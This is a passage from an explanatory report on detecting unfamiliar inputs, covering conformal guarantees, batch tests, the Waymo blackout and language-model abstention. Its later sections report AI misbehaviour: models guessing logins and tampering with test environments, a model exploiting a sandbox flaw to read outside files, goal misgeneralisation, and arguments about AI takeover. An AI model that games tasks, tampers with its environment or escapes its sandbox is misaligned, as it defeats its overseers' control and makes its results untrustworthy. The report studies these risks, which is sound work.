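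ICONIC-444 is also harder to dismiss in this way, because Krumpl and colleagues chose its objects for their size, distinctness and availability in bulk, without regard to whether they fooled a detector. Few people would mistake a wood pellet or a cigarette butt for an almond, but on the almond task GRAM accepted 91% of the pellets and 58% of the butts at the usual threshold.

How much the hard cases matter depends on how common they are. If a share *s* of unfamiliar inputs is as hard as Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest are like NINCO, the overall miss rate of EVA02 with the normalised Mahalanobis distance is

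(1 − *s*) × 16.9% + *s* × 65.0%.

This is 19% when *s* is 5% and 41% when *s* is one half. No benchmark provides a value for *s*. NINCO isn't an average case either, because its creators deliberately chose varied and challenging classes and saw no way to draw a random sample of everything that might occur.

Researchers could get the missing figure from a random sample of the inputs that a working system receives. People would label what each input shows, and researchers would count misses among all the unfamiliar ones, whether easy or hard. They would also need to choose the detector before seeing the results. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* instead reports the best of 21 detectors after testing them all, and their miss rates for DINOv3-7B ranged from 64.4% to 94.2%. The labelling would be expensive, because if 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, researchers would have to label about 65,500 inputs to find as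 many unfamiliar ones as Fi-ImageNet-1k contains. They would also have to repeat the study in several fields, since a detector that works on holiday photographs may fail elsewhere, for example by accepting cigarette butts as almonds.

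## Can developers set and check an alarm in advance?

Developers usually have to choose a detector's threshold before the system has received any unfamiliar inputs. A threshold that flags 5% of 10,000 held-back familiar inputs will flag close to 5% of new inputs from the same source. But developers still don't know what share of unfamiliar inputs it will miss, and that share can vary greatly from one kind of unfamiliar input to another.

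### An exact guarantee about false alarms

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that gives any detector a guaranteed false-alarm rate. The developer trains the detector on one part of the familiar data and uses it to score the n inputs in the other part, the calibration set. If a low score means unfamiliar, the conformal p-value of a new input x with score s(x) is

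p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score s(x) or lower) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate.

With 99 calibration inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags an input if at most four calibration inputs score as low or lower. A new familiar input comes from the same source as the other 99, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If there are no ties, the chance that it lands among the lowest five and is flagged is exactly 5%. This holds whichever score the detector uses and however familiar inputs are distributed.

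A detector can have a false-alarm rate of 5% even if its score is useless. At that rate, a detector that gives each input a random score catches only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. One that rates unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones, as density models often do with images of house numbers, catches almost none.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, about one developer in 18 gets a detector whose true false-alarm rate is above 15%. With 1,600 inputs, even a rate above 12% is very unlikely. Lower targets need more data because fewer calibration inputs determine the threshold. Bates and colleagues also provide a correction that makes the guarantee hold for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this correction increases a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector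 raises fewer alarms and misses more unfamiliar inputs.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them. It also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 familiar inputs, so only 0.18% of its alarms are real. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to find the 90. In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the detector catches a share d of those, and α is the false-alarm rate, then

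share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)α].

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The table optimistically assumes that the detector still catches 90 unfamiliar inputs at every false-alarm rate. Lowering that rate also increases misses, as it did for GRAM on the food pictures. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 shows how few of the alarms are real.

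A developer can instead limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks N inputs by p-value and flags the k lowest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/N. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most q. For q = 10% in the example, flagging 100 inputs requires p-values of 0.00001 or less. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 99,999 of them. An unfamiliar input then has to score lower than nearly all of them to be flagged, so the procedure would miss a wolf that scores like an ordinary dog.

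### Testing a batch instead of a single input

A two-sample test compares two sets of inputs to decide whether they come from the same distribution. It can detect a change that is too small to notice in one input. Suppose scores for familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for inputs from a new source have mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that examines one input at a time catches 13% of the new inputs. A test of the average score of 50 inputs detects the new source 97% of the time, because random variation largely cancels out in the average.

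This advantage depends on the whole batch coming from the new source. If only one input in ten comes from the new source, the test needs about 4,300 inputs to detect the change 95% of the time. If one in 10,000 does, as in the base-rate example, it needs more than four billion. Batch tests are therefore useful when a system has moved to a new hospital or country, but are little help in detecting rare unfamiliar inputs.

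Combining conformal p-values into a batch test can cause too many false alarms. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but conformal p-values all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually high scores, every familiar input in the batch looks slightly unfamiliar. Bates and colleagues prove that when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% on average. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is about 72% or higher. They also derive a correction that brings the average back to the intended rate.

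Many changes of source do no harm, and a test that reacts to all of them produces needless alarms. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a test for changes that are likely to cause errors. The test adapts Rejectron, the abstention algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues. It trains up to five new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. Agreeing on one more training example counts for more than disagreeing on the entire batch. If the training data determine how to label the new inputs, the new classifiers will rarely be able to disagree with the deployed one on those inputs.

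Some disagreement is possible even on familiar inputs, so the developer repeats the procedure on 100 familiar batches of the same size. The test raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those. The table shows how often a variant that measures the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions detected a change, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The figures in brackets are for the best of seven other methods in each case:

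| New source | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected pictures of CIFAR-10's classes | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

These batches are small compared with earlier work. Ginsberg and colleagues cite an older method that needed about 200 inputs to detect artificial changes such as cropping and rotation. But every input in their own test batches came from the new source, so the results don't show how well their test would work on a mix of inputs from the old and new sources. Their test also requires more computation than simpler ones.

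Even with a batch of 20, a clinic that sees five heart patients a day would wait four days for its first result, and by then the classifier would have assessed all 20 patients. This delay may be acceptable if doctors can call the patients back. But if the first wrong action does the damage, as when a drone hits a pedestrian, only a detector that works on a single input could give a warning in time. Running the test more often also produces more false alarms. A test on a fresh batch every day with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

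### Changes that no practical test can detect

Some changes would escape any batch test of realistic size. Suppose a hospital records 100 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and all 2^100 combinations are equally common. Now suppose the new patients have only a random half of those combinations. Until some combination appears twice, their records look the same as if nothing had changed, and repeats become likely only after about 2^50 (10^15) patients. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites this as a known limit on testing for uniformity. With continuous measurements, which never repeat exactly, no finite sample is enough for a fully general test.

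Bun and colleagues make the problem manageable by looking only for differences that a limited set of rules can detect. A rule might be a short decision tree that selects patients with a certain combination of symptoms. The test must raise an alarm if, for at least one rule, the share of new inputs that satisfy it differs from the share of familiar inputs that do by more than ε. If the set has VC dimension d, about d/ε² inputs are enough, ignoring a constant factor, or 4,000 when d is 10 and ε is 5%.

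The general result does not include a fast way to search through the rules. Algorithms classed as efficient exist for some sets of rules under standard reference distributions, but the bounds on their running time can still be impractically large. For rules that compare a weighted sum of n features with a threshold, the known bound is roughly n^(1/ε²), which is 100^100 steps for 100 features and an ε of 10%. A batch that passes such a test may still differ in ways that none of the chosen rules can express, so the developer has to decide beforehand which kinds of change matter.

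### Recalibrating on unlabelled inputs

The conformal guarantee fails when familiar inputs change after calibration. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate in 96 settings with pictures, text and documents. The actual rate on new familiar inputs averaged 19.4%, because their features varied differently from those of the training data.

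Some detectors try to keep up by learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. One design stores a bank of supposed outliers and adds the most unfamiliar-looking inputs from each batch. If a batch contains no outliers, everything the detector adds is familiar. Similar familiar inputs then look more suspicious, so the detector is more likely to add them next. Balachandran found that when a share ρ of the bank is familiar, the familiar share of the next additions is roughly

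0.05 + 0.95ρ.

This is higher than ρ until ρ reaches 1, so the bank keeps filling with familiar inputs.

In streams where outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, familiar inputs ended up filling more than 90% of the bank. AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points, and by 11.4 in a repeat with new random seeds. Rarer outliers made the problem worse because more batches contained none. When 1% of inputs were outliers, the bank reduced AUROC in all 96 settings.

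The opposite design adds the most familiar-looking inputs to a bank of familiar examples. It can add outliers by mistake, which makes similar outliers look familiar too. This design did far less damage in the same kind of stream, lowering AUROC by 2.6 points. Balachandran prevented the severe collapse by comparing candidates for the outlier bank only with a fixed set of familiar examples, not with the bank itself. The outlier bank then stayed mostly free of familiar inputs, but it didn't improve detection.

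A developer can also keep the stored examples and adjust only the threshold. If at most a share π of the inputs is unfamiliar, the detector can flag the lowest-scoring α(1 − π) of the whole stream. For α = 10% and π = 5%, that is 95 of every 1,000 inputs. Even if all 95 were familiar, the false-alarm rate would be at most 10%, because at least 950 of the 1,000 inputs are familiar. Balachandran's version estimates π from the stream, which requires a further assumption about how outliers score. In 1,695 tests where the old threshold had become unreliable, this version's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. But in the median test it caught only about two-thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with labels.

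Part of this loss is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose 145 of 1,000 new inputs have scores in the range that used to contain the lowest 10% of familiar inputs. All 1,000 may be familiar, with scores that have drifted downwards. Or there may be no drift, and the 145 may be 95 familiar inputs and 50 outliers with similar scores. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so a detector without labels must treat them alike. To keep false alarms at 10% in the first case, it can flag at most 100 inputs. In the second case, it then catches on average at most 100/145 of the outliers, or 69%. A detector with labels could flag all 145 inputs and catch every outlier at the same false-alarm rate.

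Balachandran proves that this ceiling applies to every method without labels that keeps its false-alarm rate at α under drift:

highest guaranteed share caught = α / [π + α(1 − π)].

For α = 10%, the ceiling is 92% when 1% of inputs are outliers and 53% when 10% are. A method can do better when outliers score lower than almost all familiar inputs. People could also settle the question by inspecting a few of the 145 inputs, since about a third would be unfamiliar in one case and none in the other.

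### Inputs designed to look familiar

Someone can alter an unfamiliar input so that a detector rates it as familiar. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested detectors on images with small alterations of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the strongest alterations they tried, detectors based on confidence and energy had AUROCs below 4%, meaning they nearly always rated the altered images as more familiar than images from CIFAR-10.

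Stoica and colleagues developed a defence that scores 25 noisy copies of each image and uses the median and spread of those scores. It raised AUROC to between 51% and 59%, depending on the underlying score, which is still close to guessing. A guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't protect against such attacks, because they alter only unfamiliar inputs. When Balachandran made outliers imitate low-scoring familiar inputs, detection got worse but the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

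### A fleet that asked for help all at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It also confirms that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

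KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer and that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. Waymo gave a state regulator the same explanation in January but declined to provide a timeline or the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

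Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The requests came at once because the cars had all met the same unusual condition. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars asked at once and each of 70 workers took a minute per request, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. Records from ordinary days wouldn't show how many cars would ask for help during a blackout. Abstention guarantees that assume help arrives before the system must act don't cover this situation.

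Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it addresses a condition the company now knows about. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets.

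## Do language models signal what they do not know?

Waymo could recognise afterwards that a blackout was an unusual condition for its cars. It is harder to say what is unusual for a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers pretrain the model on much of the public web, then adjust it with example conversations, human feedback and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Nobody can list everything this training covered. Barkley and colleagues could test for unfamiliar requests because their virtual assistant had a fixed list of jobs, but a general-purpose model has no such list.

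In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data and mislead some models. But its words are ordinary and similar riddles are common, so whether the question is unfamiliar depends on how closely it has to match the training data.

Researchers therefore study substitutes for unfamiliarity:

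| Substitute | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model can't recall | A little-known person's birthday | The type of question is familiar, and the fact may even have been in the training data |
| Questions nobody could answer | The right dose for a dog of unstated weight | The missing information has nothing to do with the model's training |
| Tasks absent from one stage of training | Mathematics, for a model that learned to rate its confidence on trivia | Pretraining may have covered similar tasks |
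| Events after training | The holder of an office that has since changed hands | The question looks the same as it did before the change |

Only events after training are certain to be missing from the training data.

### Probabilities that match accuracy

One possible signal is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when answering questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format.

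Pretraining encourages calibration. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% on a group of questions for which "yes" is right 60% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct answer), which here is

−0.6 · log 0.8 − 0.4 · log 0.2 = 0.78.

Suppose a language model gives 80% probability to one of two possible answers, and such answers are correct 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.78. Changing the 80% to 60% lowers the loss to 0.67, so pretraining pushes the model towards the accurate figure. Kalai and colleagues use the same kind of argument to derive a weaker form of calibration for whole responses. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can undo this calibration. Their paper reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

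A model that is well calibrated on familiar questions may be poorly calibrated on new ones. Anthropic researchers trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that these predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task but were not well calibrated there.

A model can look well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a model rates its confidence at 80% on each of 1,000 questions. It answers 738 of 900 familiar questions correctly and 62 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is right on only 62% of the unfamiliar questions.

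### Internal features for known and unknown names

A network may also contain a signal that does not appear in its answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these directions indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as something it could recall facts about.

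Ferrando and colleagues also ran causal tests, because a direction can match the model's knowledge without influencing its answers. They found that these directions affect whether the chat version of the model refuses to answer. They had found the directions using the version from before chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupt the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the position where the model produces its next word.

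A language model can recognise a name but lack a particular fact about it. For example, a researcher's name may appear in many papers in the training data even if the title of their dissertation never does. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. A situation can also be unusual without involving any unfamiliar name.

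*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

### Definite answers to unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, abstained when they should have. Its tests include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A response counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked, so small differences between models mean little.

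The researchers cut some of the mathematics questions down to their final sentence. A word problem about a shopper might then read only "How much money does she have left?" Many models answered such questions with a number.

Models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with unknown answers, but on almost none of a set of medical questions. Size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) abstaining about equally often on average. On a dataset of questions whose correct answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

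Training models to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to write more before answering, its accuracy on solvable problems rose, but its abstention did not improve and got worse on one dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

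Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, which helps show how each stage affects abstention. Abstention improved in most categories during training on example answers and human preferences, then declined during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The reasoning models often expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. Developers could treat those doubts as a warning, but counting them as abstentions also produced more false abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to criticise its own work. A standing instruction describing when not to answer worked better, increasing abstention without adding many false abstentions. The instruction gave the models no new facts, so at least some of the earlier failures came from not using information they already had. Kirichenko and colleagues still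 doubt that instructions alone can make models reason well about uncertainty.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers train and score models. They prove that, after pretraining, a calibrated model must produce some hallucinations, which they define as plausible but false statements. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

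The reasoning relies on Alan Turing's estimate that, in a large random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is close to the chance that the next observation will be new. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are therefore missing from it, and a model that imitates confident statements about birthdays will make up dates for the missing ones too. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it no longer imitates its training text. Later training could teach it to give that answer.

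Most tests reward language models for guessing when they do not know the answer. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, and on average scores 640 while giving 360 wrong answers.

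A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, a model that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − (1 − p) · c

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
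|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model that abstains still scores 600, but the one that guesses scores 640 − 3 × 360 = −440.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer rated fair that contained false statements. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing. They propose instead that the instructions of existing tests state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers. Researchers could then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises.

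The calculation shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from this incentive. Tülu 3 abstained less when training began to reward correct answers directly, which fits the explanation.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions about business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

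wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The rates for leading models differ widely. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

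These rates leave out the questions that a model answered correctly, so they are much higher than the share of all questions it got wrong. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score and the hallucination rate together imply the figures for Opus 5.5 below:

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Net score |
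|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

The ranking depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Opus 5.5 ranks first when only right answers count, but Carbon ranks first on the net score, which uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, Argon would score about 29, Carbon 16 and Opus 5.5 −91, although the models might have abstained more if the instructions had stated that penalty.

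Leaving partial answers aside, Argon answered about half of the questions and was right on 96% of those. Its low hallucination rate therefore did not come from refusing every question, which would give any model a rate of zero. Carbon was right on 93% of the questions it answered, and Opus 5.5 on 79%. These results suggest that the Gemini models are quite good at distinguishing facts they can recall from facts they can't, at least for questions of this kind.

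This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. A model trained to abstain on short factual questions it would get wrong may abstain reliably on similar questions but still carry on with an unusual task in which no particular fact is missing. A rate of 59% also does not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would carry on with such a task, since it may have learned to guess only when answering questions.

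Guessing rates can also change quickly between versions of a model. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of the test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower. The later Gemini 4 figures come from a revised set of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Changes this large suggest that the rate depends heavily on training choices, as well as on how much a model knows.

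### Agents that can hand over a task

An agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, has to decide when to act and when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied this decision in eight models. The models had to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, people's judgements of toxic comments and which of two films a user would prefer. Under Chow's rule, if a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should hand over the decision whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

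To find the thresholds the models actually used, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. For example, they might tell a model that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand over the decision. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its estimated threshold was above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

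The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and used each model's choices to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. An agent with these errors would ask for unnecessary help when its estimates were too low and make avoidable mistakes when they were too high.

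Reasoning before choosing helped the models when the prompt also stated the relative penalty for a mistake. With both changes, the small model Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices rose from 62% to 79%. Either change alone made almost no difference. With reasoning alone, its predictions improved, but it handed over fewer decisions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better results still by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt and calculating the expected cost of acting. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of this training. When they removed the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made up its own. It had learned to use a known error rate, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation usually has to estimate that rate itself.

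An agent may also detect partway through a task that it is likely to fail. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes an agent that keeps updating its estimated chance of success as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model when it estimates that continuing would lead to a greater loss than handing over. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from bad decisions depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, and identifies confident errors as the main source of failure.

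Suppose failure is a loss of 10 and handing over is a loss of 1. The agent should hand over if its chance of success is below 90%. If it estimates 95% when the true chance is 40%, it continues, with an expected loss of 6. Shaikh's agent learns to estimate its chance of success from records of earlier attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures. On a task unlike any in those records, the estimate may be poorly calibrated, and the bound on the extra loss may then be too loose to be useful.

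## Would detecting unfamiliar inputs catch dangerous changes?

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs prevents harm only when the harmful behaviour follows an unfamiliar input, and often it doesn't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to make predictions based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A patient whose doctor doesn't yet suspect an infection can have an ordinary record, so an OOD detector would be unlikely to flag it.

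| | Harmless behaviour | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Input looks familiar | A classifier labels an ordinary dog correctly, and no alarm sounds | A tool misses sepsis in a patient with an ordinary record, and no alarm sounds |
| Input looks unfamiliar | A classifier labels a dog in a raincoat correctly, and an alarm wastes someone's time | Driverless cars stall in a blackout, and an alarm could help |

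Better detectors can help with cases like the blackout, but the most pessimistic arguments about advanced AI concern harmful behaviour on inputs that may look ordinary.

### A regime that nobody can test

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns AI systems much more capable than people. Yudkowsky argues that developers can train and test such a system only in conditions where they can survive its mistakes. Its good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones on the first attempt, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to correct it.

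Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the two regimes "Before" and "After" in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI has no realistic option of killing everyone in the first regime but does in the second. They compare testing an AI in the first regime to testing a co-worker, Bob, as a country's future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob can do little there, and the townspeople can remove him, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for a fake opportunity differs from an AI that understands a real one.

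In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside its training, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that its good behaviour will not carry over. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, he argues, and training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. No comparable process corrects the AI's goals towards those its developers intended. Soares imagines a team that trains an AI, inside video games, to let certain characters switch it off. That training fails once the AI's abilities leap ahead, because an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

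Soares's main evidence is an analogy with natural selection, which favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans invented contraception once they could reason well enough. This is a single case, and Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection had because they can foresee the problem.

Only one part of the argument depends on nobody noticing the move from Before to After. If developers knew that the next model would cause that move, they could decide not to build it. Yudkowsky doubts that events would leave them time to react, and expects other groups to build a similar system within a few years anyway. The rest of the argument would hold even with a perfect alarm, because developers could know when to stop but still not know how the AI would behave if they went on.

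### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can keep its skills in new conditions but use them for a goal nobody intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin.

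During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same rewards, so the agent had no reason to prefer the first. A level with the coin in a new place has the same walls and obstacles as any other, so a detector would flag it only if it were sensitive to the coin's position. Checking for low confidence wouldn't help either, because the agent could still reach the end. Comparing several agents that fit the training data, as Rejectron does with classifiers, could reveal the problem, but only if at least one of them pursued the coin.

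Current models also carry unwanted behaviour into new tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes training tasks that showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, some of which ended up rewarding guesses. Anthropic then built new tasks without that flaw, and every production Claude model it tested tried to guess a login in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tampered with its environment in more serious ways in about 20% of runs. Unlike in the coin experiment, training had directly rewarded the wrong behaviour, but the behaviour still spread to tasks that had never rewarded it.

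### New abilities, same inputs

Anthropic had checked its training tasks for such flaws beforehand. The checks failed partly because it used older, less capable models, which could not find some of the ways to cheat. The new model could do more with the tasks, but the tasks themselves had not changed, so a detector that compared them with earlier ones would have found no difference.

The harm a system does depends on its input, its abilities and its options, such as the tools and permissions it has. An input detector computes its score from the input alone, so the score stays the same when the system's abilities or options change, even though that change can make a harmless input disastrous. For example, the request "Delete the old backups" is safe when an assistant can only suggest commands, but riskier when it can run them on a company's servers.

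Developers know which permissions they have granted, so they don't need a detector for those. Options that the model finds itself are harder to track. An outside tester gave Fable 5.1 coding tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model hadn't hidden what it did or altered anything outside the test. But the tester learned only from a later search that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing.

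A detector that monitors a model's internal activity has a better chance of picking up new abilities. But each new model has different internal activity, so developers have to collect a new sample of what is normal for it. If the dangerous change is already in that sample, the detector will treat it as normal.

### Whether models can tell tests from real use

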